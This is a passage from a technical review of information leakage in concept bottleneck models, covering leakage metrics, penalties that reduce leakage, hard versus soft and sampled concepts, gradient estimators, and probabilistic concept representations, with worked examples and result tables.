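The most direct measure asks how much the activations reveal about the label to someone who already knows every true concept value. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

I(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

Here *y* is the label, *c* is the set of true yes-or-no concept values and *ĉ* is the set of soft activations. H is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the label in bits. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, knowing that an animal has fur and a tail leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether it is a cat or a dog, and also knowing the activations leaves none. Leakage is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all the information the task requires.

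Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the same quantity with two classifiers. Classifier *a* predicts the label from the activations and the true concepts together, and classifier *b* from the true concepts alone. The estimate is the average, over *N* test cases, of how much more probability *a* gives to the right label, on a logarithmic scale:

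Leakage ≈ (1/*N*) Σ [log *p*<sub>a</sub>(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*) − log *p*<sub>b</sub>(*y* | *c*)]

They tested it on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the activations. The estimate generally fell as they reduced the leakage, but its reliability depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results, and random forests gave the least steady. Some estimates were noisy enough to be negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. In a first test on trained soft CBMs, leakage fell as λ rose, as expected.

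Parisini and colleagues instead score each concept and each pair of concepts. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) score compares what activation *i* reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals:

CTL<sub>*i*</sub> = max(0, [I(*ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub>; *y*) − I(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>; *y*)] / H(*y*))

Their interconcept leakage (ICL) score does the same for what two activations reveal about each other:

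ICL<sub>*ij*</sub> = max(0, I(*ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub>; *ĉ*<sub>*j*</sub>) / √(H(*ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub>) H(*ĉ*<sub>*j*</sub>)) − I(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>; *c*<sub>*j*</sub>) / √(H(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>) H(*c*<sub>*j*</sub>)))

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and a model's overall score is the average over its concepts or pairs. In the cat and dog example, the activation of "fur" fully identifies the animal even though the concept's true value gives no information about it, so its CTL is 1. A designer can use the individual scores to find which concepts are riskiest to correct.

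CTL and the conditional measure can disagree. Suppose the "red wing" activation also encodes beak shape, which is already on the concept list. CTL counts this as leakage, but the conditional measure does not, because someone who knows all the true concepts learns nothing new from it. CTL can also miss leakage that the conditional measure counts. Suppose the fur and tail activations both vary widely between photographs, and only the difference between them identifies the animal. CTL is then low, because each activation alone carries little information about the label.

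Debole and colleagues test for leakage without estimating mutual information. They rank concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the least relevant. They then train one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted values. A large difference in F1 score between the two classifiers indicates leakage when the concepts are irrelevant to the label. In their illustration, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps to predict "male".

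Park retrains the whole model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the images. If a model predicts only through its concepts, its accuracy should then fall to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and 1% on CIFAR-100. Any accuracy above chance is due to leakage. The test measures how much leakage the architecture and training procedure allow, so it does not show how much a particular finished model leaks.

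### Do the scores predict what corrections will do?

Ordinary accuracy figures do not show whether activations carry information beyond the concepts they represent. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft CBMs on computer-drawn scenes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and labels with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced all the activations with true concept values, the λ = 0.01 model's accuracy fell about 67 percentage points short of what a label predictor can achieve from true concepts, while the λ = 0.1 model lost no accuracy.

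They tested the leakage scores against this shortfall, the intervention score. The intervention score is the accuracy of a new label predictor trained and tested on true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given true concepts. They trained dozens of CBMs on each dataset, using logits or probabilities and varying λ, and calculated how strongly each leakage score correlated with the intervention score. For comparison, they included the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), an older measure that uses a small network, trained on each activation, to predict the true value of every other concept.

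| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six artificial datasets | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL was the best guide overall, and the only one whose correlation was statistically significant on every dataset. But its correlation of 0.72 on CUB accounts for only about half of the variation between models, and its 0.49 on the skin lesions for about a quarter. Some of the correlation probably comes from λ, which affects both leakage and the response to corrections. A designer can use CTL to choose between models, but should still test the corrections.

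The intervention score can also miss leakage. In the cat and dog example, a new label predictor trained on true concepts gets 50%, and so does the original model once both concepts are set to their true values. The shortfall is zero, although the model relies entirely on leakage. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that good performance after correction does not rule out leakage, although poor performance is a sure sign of it. Makonnen and colleagues did not test their measure against interventions.

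A low leakage score can also mislead if the model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports CTL for four architectures, each trained once. An ordinary CBM scored 0.052, and ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a distribution over vectors, scored 0.108. An energy-based model, which rates how well concepts and labels fit together, scored 0.002. Its activations leaked little because it predicted the label from the image rather than from the activations.

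### Can a real-valued activation be made to carry less?

Rounding activations removes most of the information they carry beyond the concept itself, but it also removes degrees of confidence and severity. Several methods keep the real values and try to limit this extra information.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo leave some leakage in and make it visible. They train a decision tree on true yes-or-no concepts, which sorts the cases into groups. Where a group still contains several labels, a second tree splits it further using calibrated probabilities. They estimate the leakage at that point by how much the split reduces uncertainty about the label. In the cat and dog example, the first tree would put every animal in one group, and the split "fur above 0.90" would separate the cats from the dogs, which counts as one bit of leakage. A user can see which predictions depend on such splits.

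*Concept Flow Models* (2026) also uses a tree, with separate concepts at each branching point. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed with random sums that enough meaningless concepts can keep the classes separable in an ordinary bottleneck. A tree with *m* branching points needs about *m* times as many, because each point has its own classification problem and its own concepts. This makes meaningless concepts less useful, but any single activation can still leak information.

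### Penalties on surplus information

Other researchers add a penalty to the training loss, following an idea called the information bottleneck: keep what a representation needs for its purpose and discard the rest. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the information that the activations hold about the input. Leaving out a constant, one of their two losses is

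*L*<sub>Y</sub> + *L*<sub>C</sub> + β I(*X*; *Ĉ*)

where *L*<sub>Y</sub> and *L*<sub>C</sub> are the label and concept losses and β sets the strength of the penalty. The other avoids estimating the mutual information directly. It uses *L*<sub>Y</sub> + (1 − β)(*L*<sub>C</sub> − H(*Ĉ*)), where the entropy term favours less confident concept predictions.

On CUB, both penalties cut the OIS of a jointly trained soft CBM from 4.7 to 2.0 (lower is better), and label accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%. After Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the concepts, the score fell from 16.3 to about 13.2. They also report steadier gains from corrections.

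It is less clear whether the penalty works for the stated reason. Galliamov and colleagues found that ordinary CBMs held less information about the input than penalised ones, although the penalty should reduce that information. They suggest that ordinary CBMs compress too much and discard useful features. The leakage results also rest on OIS and a related score, the Niche Impurity Score, which measures a concept's information in groups of other activations. Parisini and colleagues found that OIS was well above zero even for hard CBMs and varied widely when recalculated for the same model. They also found that the niche score tended to fall as leakage rose.

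The penalty is also a blunt instrument. The information an activation holds about the image has two parts:

I(*X*; *Ĉ*) = I(*C*; *Ĉ*) + I(*X*; *Ĉ* | *C*)

The first part is information about the true concept, which the model should keep. The second is all other information about the image. Penalising the sum pushes the model to reduce both parts, and only the concept loss helps preserve the first.

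Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the second part, separately for each concept, in what they call a minimal CBM. They do this by giving each activation a target that depends on nothing but the true concept value: 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. With *z*<sub>*j*</sub> for the activation of concept *j* and *t*(*c*<sub>*j*</sub>) for its target, the loss is

*L*<sub>Y</sub> + β Σ *L*<sub>C,*j*</sub> + γ Σ (*z*<sub>*j*</sub> − *t*(*c*<sub>*j*</sub>))²

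The last term pulls all images that have the concept towards the same value, so cats and dogs would both move towards 3 for "fur". The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each activation during training, so the label predictor cannot rely on tiny remaining differences. The cat's 0.92 and 0.88 are 2.44 and 1.99 as logits. With this noise added to each, the rule "fur minus tail" would identify the animal correctly only about 62% of the time.

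To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties that affect the label off the concept list. They then calculated the percentage of uncertainty about these properties that the activations removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The first two datasets contain controlled synthetic scenes, and AwA2 contains animal photographs.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary CBM | Leakage, weak penalty | Leakage, strong penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary CBM | Label accuracy, weak penalty | Label accuracy, strong penalty |
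|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the synthetic scenes, the strong penalty removed the leakage and most of the label accuracy, because the label is hard to predict from the concepts alone. Almudévar and colleagues regard the lower figure as the fair measure. Concept accuracy hardly changed; on CUB it fell from 96.3% to 95.8%.

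Activations can carry extra information even when their leakage score is low, as the Shapes3D row shows. With the weak penalty, the leakage score for the unlisted properties (floor and wall colours) was only 2.5%, but the model still identified every shape. The concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy, so the activations must have carried information about the shape in a way the score missed.

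On photographs, the penalty had much less effect. On CUB, the ordinary CBM retained as much information about the unlisted attributes as a network trained without concepts, and the strong penalty removed about a third of it. On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty removed about a twentieth. The ordinary CBMs also kept information that was useless for predicting the label. On Shapes3D, their activations reduced uncertainty about the scene's orientation by 20.6%, while the minimal CBM's activations did not reduce it at any penalty strength.

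### Which activation goes with a true concept?

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the usual way of correcting a soft CBM has a deeper fault. To set a concept to "present", a user needs to know what activation the model would produce if the concept were present. An ordinary CBM defines only the probability of the concept given the activation, because the activation may depend on many other things in the image.

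In practice, users of logit models fill the gap with an inverted sigmoid or, as Koh and colleagues did, a high percentile. By Bayes' rule, the activations that go with a true concept follow

*p*(*z* | *c*) = *p*(*c* | *z*) *p*(*z*) / *p*(*c*)

so they depend on *p*(*z*), how often the model produces each value, and the inverse sigmoid ignores this. Suppose the logits for "red wing" cluster around 6 in birds with red wings and around −6 in the rest. Inverting the sigmoid at 0.95 gives 2.9, a value that almost no bird receives and that the label predictor has hardly met in training. A percentile does reflect how the model's outputs are spread, though it suits rare concepts badly.

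They also reject the assumption that a concept with several categories can be split into separate yes-or-no concepts. They trained a CBM with such yes-or-no concepts on points from four intertwined spirals, with some categories much rarer than others. It predicted the most common category too often and sometimes gave two categories a probability close to 1 for the same point. A minimal CBM that treated the four categories as mutually exclusive was unsure between them only where the spirals overlapped.

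A minimal CBM is designed so that a user corrects a concept by setting its activation to 3 for "present" or −3 for "absent". This makes corrections simple, but they affect the concept alone only if the penalty has removed all other information from the activation. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty left most of this surplus information in place, so setting an activation to 3 also erases any of it that the label predictor was using.

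## How does a model work with yes-or-no concepts?

If a concept activation can only be 0 or 1, a label predictor cannot use the difference between probabilities of 0.92 and 0.88, because both become 1. Researchers call models that work this way hard CBMs, but the name covers two procedures, and only one of them discards the probabilities.

The simpler procedure is thresholding. The concept predictor computes a probability for each concept, the model rounds it to 0 or 1, and the label predictor receives the rounded values. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) defines a hard CBM this way.

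The other procedure is marginalisation. Havasi and colleagues train the label predictor on yes-or-no values but round nothing when the model makes a prediction. They average the label predictor's output over the possible combinations of concept values, weighting each by its probability:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*y* | *c*) *p*(*c* | *x*)

Here *c* is one combination of yeses and noes, and the sum runs over all such combinations. Later papers tend to blur the distinction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues and Almudévar and colleagues both describe Havasi's model as using "binarized" concept predictions, which a reader could easily take to mean thresholding.

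### Exactly one of two

Suppose the label is "exactly one of two concepts is present", and the concept predictor gives the first concept a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.6. If the concepts are independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| First concept | Second concept | Probability | Exactly one present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | Yes |
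| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | No |

Thresholding rounds both probabilities up to 1, which selects the top row and gives "no" with full confidence. Averaging adds the probabilities of the two "yes" rows, so the probability of "yes" is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. Both methods favour "no", but only averaging shows how close the decision was.

A soft CBM passes the pair (0.9, 0.6) directly to the label predictor. If the label predictor learned from true concept values, its training data covered only the four rows of the table, and nothing in them determines the output for values in between. Writing *a* and *b* for the two inputs, all of these formulas reproduce the table perfectly:

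| Formula | Output for (0.9, 0.6) |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* − 2*ab* | 0.42 |
| The absolute difference between *a* and *b* | 0.30 |
| (*a* − *b*)² | 0.09 |
| *a* + *b*, or 2 − *a* − *b* if that is smaller | 0.50 |

Thresholding and averaging can also lead to opposite decisions. If a label requires three independent concepts and each has a probability of 0.7, thresholding gives "yes", even though the probability that all three are present is only 0.34.

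Averaging takes more computation. The 112 bird concepts have about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> possible combinations, so Havasi and colleagues draw 200 at random, according to their probabilities, and average the label predictor's output over those. In the "exactly one" example, an average over 200 draws would typically differ from 0.42 by about 0.035. The same photograph can therefore receive slightly different label probabilities on two runs.

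### When are probabilities as good as averaging?

Passing probabilities to the label predictor gives exactly the averaged answer if the concepts are independent given the image and the label predictor is linear in each concept separately. Linear here means that the output changes in a straight line as one concept goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. The formula *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is linear in this sense, which is why it gives 0.42. Independence matters because the average of *ab* equals the product of the two averages only if the concepts are independent.

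If the second concept occurs only alongside the first, both are present with a probability of 0.6, and the right answer falls to 0.30. If the concepts occur together as rarely as their probabilities allow, it rises to 0.50.

The expected value of a weighted sum doesn't depend on whether the concepts are independent, because the sum doesn't multiply them together. In one of Havasi and colleagues' datasets, the task is to predict an early warning score from hospital records. The score adds 3 points for severe hypotension (very low blood pressure) and 1 for mild fever. If these have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the expected score is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.7, whether or not the two tend to occur together. Thresholding would set both probabilities to 1 and give a score of 4.

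Most label predictors end with a sigmoid or softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. These functions are not linear, so the two methods usually differ. Park therefore explains the scores that go into the function, called logits. If the label predictor is linear up to that point, a species' logit, averaged over the possible concept values, equals a baseline (its value for an average training image) plus one contribution per concept. Each contribution is the concept's weight multiplied by the difference between its probability for this image and its average probability in training. For a photograph of a rose-breasted grosbeak, the largest contributions came from the belly and breast not having a solid pattern. The contributions add up to the difference between this photograph's averaged logit and the baseline, not to the 83% probability given with the prediction.

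### Concepts that exclude each other

Separate yes-or-no predictions work badly when only one of several concepts can be true. Suppose a wing is either red or brown, and the concept predictor gives each colour a probability of 0.5. If the model treats the two concepts as independent, a quarter of its samples have a wing that is both red and brown, and another quarter have a wing that is neither. Half of the samples in the average therefore describe impossible birds, and a label predictor trained on true concepts was never trained on such combinations. Havasi and colleagues point out that a soft CBM can learn that two probabilities belong to mutually exclusive concepts, but a hard CBM cannot.

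Thresholding can also fail by leaving the wing with no colour. If the probabilities are 0.45 for red, 0.40 for brown and 0.15 for black, none exceeds the 0.5 threshold.

Treating the group as one categorical concept solves this. Ragkousis and Parbhoo apply a softmax function to each group of mutually exclusive concepts and train each group with a single loss, while every independent concept keeps its own sigmoid. Rounding then selects the most probable colour, and averaging over a group of five colours takes five terms instead of 32. A user chooses one colour, which rules out the others.

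A single-choice concept only works if its categories exclude each other. A magpie's wing is both black and white, so a single-choice colour concept would force an error that separate yes-or-no concepts would avoid. Capturing looser associations, such as a black crown usually coming with a black throat, requires a model of how concepts vary together.

### Training through a yes or no

Neural networks learn by calculating the gradient, which is how much a small change in each internal number would affect the loss. Rounding prevents this kind of learning because it makes the gradient zero. Raising a probability from 0.85 to 0.86 leaves the rounded value at 1, so the loss doesn't change.

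Independent training avoids the problem because the label predictor learns from annotated concepts, so no gradient has to pass through the rounding. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) combines independent training with thresholding to minimise leakage. However, the label predictor cannot adapt to the concept predictor's mistakes. If the concept predictor often confuses two beak shapes, the label predictor never learns to give beak shape less weight.

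Joint training needs an estimate of the gradient instead. In the earlier example, the label predictor gives "cardinal" a probability of 0.982 if the wing is red and 0.018 if it is not. If "red wing" has a probability of 0.70, the averaged output is 0.69. A small increase in the concept's logit raises this output at a rate of 0.70 × 0.30 × (0.982 − 0.018) = 0.202, which is the gradient an estimator should recover.

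The REINFORCE estimator draws a yes or no at random and multiplies the resulting output by the gradient of the log-probability of that draw:

∇ E[*p*(*y* | *c*)] = E[*p*(*y* | *c*) ∇ log *p*(*c* | *x*)]

For a single yes-or-no concept, the last factor is the drawn value minus its probability. A "yes" gives 0.982 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.295, and a "no" gives 0.018 × (0 − 0.70) = −0.013. Because "yes" is drawn 70% of the time, these average to 0.202, so the estimate is unbiased.

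But individual draws are noisy, and the noise grows with the number of concepts. A single output value adjusts every concept at once, so it takes many draws to tell which concept made the difference. Havasi and colleagues use REINFORCE only for a set of extra, unnamed concepts, and note that it works well with few dimensions.

The straight-through method passes the rounded or sampled value forward, but calculates the gradient as if the model had passed on the probability. In the cardinal example, it estimates a gradient of 0.030 for both "yes" and "no". This removes the noise, but the estimate is only about a seventh of the true gradient, because the method measures the slope of the label predictor's curve at 0 and 1, where it is nearly flat, and the curve rises mostly in between.

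The Gumbel-Softmax method replaces the yes or no with a softened random value:

*c* = σ((*l* + *g*) / τ)

where *l* is the concept's logit, *g* is random noise and τ is a "temperature". If *l* = 0.85 and the noise happens to be 0.4, the result is 0.78 at a temperature of 1, 0.92 at 0.5 and almost exactly 1 at 0.05. The formula is smooth, so gradients can pass through it. At high temperatures, though, the label predictor trains on fractions that it will not receive in use. At low temperatures the gradient is close to zero for most draws and very large for the few in which *l* + *g* is near zero.

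Vandenhirtz and colleagues combine the last two methods. The label predictor receives a strict 0 or 1, while the gradient is computed from the softened version. Park does the same, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 during training. The gradients are still biased with this combination.

### What can a user check and change?

A user can judge "red wing: yes" against a single photograph, but needs many photographs to check whether "red wing: 0.70" is calibrated. The same difficulty arises when a user inspects probabilities that the model computes by averaging yes-or-no samples.

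Corrections are also simpler. The user marks a concept as present by setting it to 1, without the percentiles that Koh and colleagues used for logits. Under independent training, the label predictor has learned from these same 0s and 1s. Vandenhirtz and colleagues compute a new logit for a corrected concept, but only to update related concepts. The label predictor still receives the known 0 or 1.

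Yes-or-no concepts also let a user check the label predictor on every possible input. Ten concepts give 1,024 possible inputs, so a hospital could list them all and check that adding "severe hypotension" never lowers a patient's risk score. With 112 concepts there are too many inputs to list, but a short rule can still cover them all. One version of *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* trains neural networks as label predictors, searches for equations that reproduce their predictions from the concepts, and then replaces the networks with the equations. A user can work through such an equation by hand, but with fractional inputs they would have to work out what 0.7 of a concept means.

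Thresholding, however, makes a borderline case look like a clear one. Concepts with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both appear as "yes", so the user can't tell which to check first. If a slight change in lighting lowers the first to 0.49, the label predictor receives "no" instead of "yes" for that concept, and the label may change. Averaging avoids both problems if the screen shows the probabilities.

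A yes-or-no label loses more information when the concept varies in degree. Havasi and colleagues' hospital dataset keeps some of that information by dividing a measurement into bands, so that "mild" and "severe" hypotension are separate concepts. Patients within a band still get the same label, whether they are just past the cut-off or far beyond it.

### Codes without names

All these models need a list of named concepts, but a model can also learn its own discrete categories. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes a system that learns them without concept labels. It encodes each object in an image as several blocks of continuous numbers, with different blocks for different factors such as colour, and then assigns discrete symbols to the blocks.

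A symbol has no meaning for a user until someone looks at the objects that share it and gives it a name. This inspection may show that the model's categories differ from human ones. In one example from *Neural Concept Binder*, the system has two symbols for purple, and the user merges them by replacing one with the other. Users can also add a concept. But if the underlying numbers do not separate two properties, changing the symbols will not help, and the encoder needs further training.

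Names found in this way are a user's interpretation. Park's model, which also learns unlabelled categories, put Brewer's blackbirds, an American crow and a groove-billed ani in one category. These birds come from different families but are all uniformly black, so "all-black bird" is a reasonable name. The model learned the category without that definition, so a user would still need to check the name against more images before relying on it.

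### Can a yes-or-no value leak?

Parisini and colleagues define a hard CBM as one that is trained independently and converts its concept activations to binary values before passing them to the label predictor. They hold that such models have no leakage "by definition". In their experiments, the models' leakage scores did not differ significantly from zero.

A model with yes-or-no concepts loses accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the concepts from several datasets and trained label predictors on the true values of the rest. Accuracy fell from 100% to 84% on CUB and to 66% on one set of synthetic scenes. A soft CBM can recover some of the lost accuracy through leakage, but a hard one cannot.

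Other researchers maintain that hard concepts do leak. Most of them rely on an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues used random boundaries through images of digits as concepts. The table shows how accurately these meaningless concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from real-valued activations |
|---|---|---|
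| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the yes-or-no values carry information about the label. Each boundary splits the images in two, and ten boundaries can divide them into as many as 1,024 groups. Images of the same digit resemble one another and tend to fall in the same groups, so a label predictor can learn which groups contain mostly odd digits.

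The experiment is evidence that a hard CBM with many concepts can predict labels well even if the concepts have no sensible connection to the label. It does not show leakage in the sense of information that a concept's true value lacks. The true value of each random concept is the side of the boundary the input falls on, which is itself informative about the digit. Someone who knew all the true values would learn nothing more from a perfect hard activation, so the conditional measure of leakage would be zero.

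Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "leakage" for both problems. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei's experiment as evidence that hard concepts leak, "albeit weaker", but their tests use only soft concepts. Sun and colleagues also cite it, but their leakage test does not include a hard CBM. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) states that hard concepts leak significantly more than soft ones, but the real-valued activations in Mahinpei's experiment were more informative at every number of concepts.

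Yes-or-no activations can leak in the strict sense through their errors. In the earlier example, all the cats and dogs have fur and a tail. If the concept predictor misses the tail on 30% of the dogs but never on a cat, a label predictor trained on these rounded outputs can learn that "no tail" means "dog", which raises its accuracy from 50% to 65%. Under independent training, the label predictor learns from the true values, where every animal has a tail, so it cannot learn this pattern.

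Thresholding makes such leakage easier to detect. If the rounded activations match the true concepts on every image, they cannot contain any extra information, so any leakage must show up as concept errors. In this example, the "tail" activation is wrong for 15% of the animals, whereas a soft CBM can separate cats from dogs with no concept errors.

### Why averaging can still leak

Averaging lacks this safeguard. Each sample given to the label predictor contains only yeses and noes, but the probabilities determine how often each combination occurs, so they affect the final output.

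Suppose joint training produces a label predictor that answers "cat" for fur without a tail, "dog" for a tail without fur, and gives each animal a probability of 0.5 otherwise. With independent sampling, the average works out as

*p*(cat) = 0.5 + (*p*(fur) − *p*(tail)) / 2

If cats receive 0.92 for fur and 0.88 for tail, and dogs receive 0.88 for fur and 0.92 for tail, the model gives each cat a 0.52 probability of being a cat and each dog a 0.48 probability of being a cat. Choosing the more probable label is right every time, even though both concepts are correctly above 0.5 for every animal. If the model averaged 200 samples instead of using the exact formula, it would be right about nine times in ten.

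Joint training can widen the gap because more confident concept predictions reduce the label loss. If cats received 0.99 for fur and 0.51 for tail, the probability of "cat" would rise to 0.74, and concept accuracy would still be 100%. Thresholding both concepts or setting them to their true values would remove the difference. Independent training removes the pressure to create it because the label loss never adjusts the concept predictor.

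In Park's CIFAR-10 experiments, the label loss affected the concept probabilities in a jointly trained model that averages over yes-or-no samples. Reducing the weight on concept errors from 3 to 0.1 raised label accuracy from 69.3% to 75.0%. Concept accuracy barely changed, falling from 86.4% to 86.1%, but the average gap between the concepts' predicted and observed frequencies grew from 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points. Some of the gain in label accuracy may come from leakage. However, average accuracy over a series of corrections also rose, from 84.2% to 85.1%, so the change in the probabilities did not make corrections less useful.

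Park trained models on CIFAR-100 with shuffled concept labels, so any accuracy above 1% was due to leakage. A hard CBM that averages over samples scored 1.0%. The stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, which also passes on sampled yes-or-no values, scored 5.0%, and a label-free model with real-valued activations scored 65.3%. Park also trained the models on the correct concept labels and then replaced all predicted concepts with their true values. The hard CBM's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1%, whereas a model that depended heavily on leakage would have become less accurate.

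## What does a distribution over a single concept add?

A probability of 0.5 for "red wing" may come from a photograph so dark that careful observers would split evenly, or from a model with almost no similar photographs to learn from. A distribution over the probability itself can separate the two. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β:

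mean = α / (α + β)  variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (α + β + 1)

The parameters act as counts of evidence for and against the concept. Suppose the model starts from Beta(1,1), under which every probability is equally plausible. If it then learns from 98 similar photographs, 49 of which show a red wing, the result is Beta(50,50). Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but Beta(50,50) places 95% of its probability between about 0.40 and 0.60. One more photograph of a red wing would move the mean of Beta(1,1) to 0.67, but the mean of Beta(50,50) only to 0.505.

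### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

Uncertainty in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) comes from ambiguity in the input, and more training would not remove it. Uncertainty in the model (epistemic uncertainty) comes from limited training data or a poor model, so better training can reduce it. *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (2022) links the mean of a Beta distribution to aleatoric uncertainty and its variance to epistemic uncertainty.

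Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, define both exactly. They write *p*\* for the answers that an unlimited number of competent annotators would give, and *p* for the model's prediction:

data uncertainty = H(*p*\*)  model uncertainty = D<sub>KL</sub>(*p*\* ‖ *p*)

H is entropy, and D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the prediction is from the annotators' answers. Suppose the model gives "red wing" a probability of 0.5. If half the annotators would call the wing red, data uncertainty is 1 bit and model uncertainty is 0. If all of them would, data uncertainty is 0 and model uncertainty is 1 bit.

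Nobody knows *p*\* for a new photograph, so every method has to estimate the two quantities, and most fail to separate them. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues cite a benchmark of nineteen methods in which the estimates of data and model uncertainty had correlations of at least 0.78. They attribute this to computing both estimates from the same predictions.

The distinction matters more for the user than for label prediction. The probability that a concept is present is the mean of its Beta distribution. Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both have a mean of 0.5, so a hard CBM that averages over independent yes-or-no concepts predicts the same label from either.

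### A cloud of vectors

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, place the distribution over a vector instead of a probability. Their model, ProbCBM, works as follows:

1. An image network extracts features, and a separate module for each concept turns them into 16 means and 16 variances. These define a normal distribution, which one can picture as a cloud of possible vectors.
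2. The model draws 50 sample vectors from the cloud.
3. It compares each sample, *z*, with two learned vectors, *z*⁺ for "present" and *z*⁻ for "absent". The sample's probability is σ(*a*(‖*z* − *z*⁻‖ − ‖*z* − *z*⁺‖)), where the bars denote distance and *a* is a learned scale.
4. The average over the samples is the concept's probability, and the geometric mean of the 16 variances is its uncertainty.
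5. To predict the label, the model joins the samples for all concepts, passes them through a linear layer, and measures the distance to a learned vector for each class.

If *a* is 5, a sample 1.0 away from "present" and 1.4 away from "absent" gets a probability of σ(2), or 0.88. A tight cloud halfway between the two vectors gives about 0.5 for every sample. A wide cloud centred on the same point gives some samples near 1 and others near 0. These also average 0.5, but the user sees much higher uncertainty.

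Kim and colleagues explain that the model needs both learned vectors because, with only a "present" vector, training would push images without the concept far away in any direction. The distributions for those images would then be wide even when the concept was plainly absent. A training penalty also keeps the variances from shrinking to zero.

Uncertainty about the concepts also passes to the label, because a linear layer turns one normal distribution into another. To correct a concept, the user replaces its distribution with the learned vector for the true value. That vector has no spread, so the correction also reduces the label's uncertainty.

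ProbCBM classified bird species in CUB with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary CBM. A version that represented concepts as fixed vectors instead of distributions reached 67.7%, and using the mean of each distribution instead of samples gave 67.9%. The distributions therefore did not reduce accuracy or add much to it.

### Votes from a thinned network

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction, running the same image through the network many times. This approximates a Bayesian model, in which the network's weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. Each run is then like a prediction from one plausible network, and disagreement between runs is a sign of model uncertainty.

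*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* runs the model repeatedly with dropout, rounds each run's concept probability to yes or no, and uses the share of yes runs as the activation. Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.88 would both round to yes on nearly every run, so both activations would be about 1. Averaging the unrounded probabilities would preserve the difference.

The paper tested this mostly on clusters of points in a plane. In the first dataset, each combination of concept and label had its own cluster, so the concept was easy to predict but useless for predicting the label. The label predictor gave each test case the most common label among the three training cases with the closest activations. The table shows label accuracy.

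| Dataset | Rounded, one run | Rounded, then averaged | Probability, one run | Probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to the label | 49.5% | 49.7% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| Concepts absent from every case | 47.4% | 48.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Odd or even digits, with the two named digits removed | 50.5% | 50.2% | 67.3% | 64.9% |
| Concept slightly ambiguous for one label | 48.6% | 59.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
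| Concept impossible to determine for one label | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

In the first three datasets, the true concepts do not help predict the label, so accuracy well above 50% must come from leakage. Averaging probabilities over many runs barely reduced this leakage, while averaging rounded predictions kept accuracy at chance.

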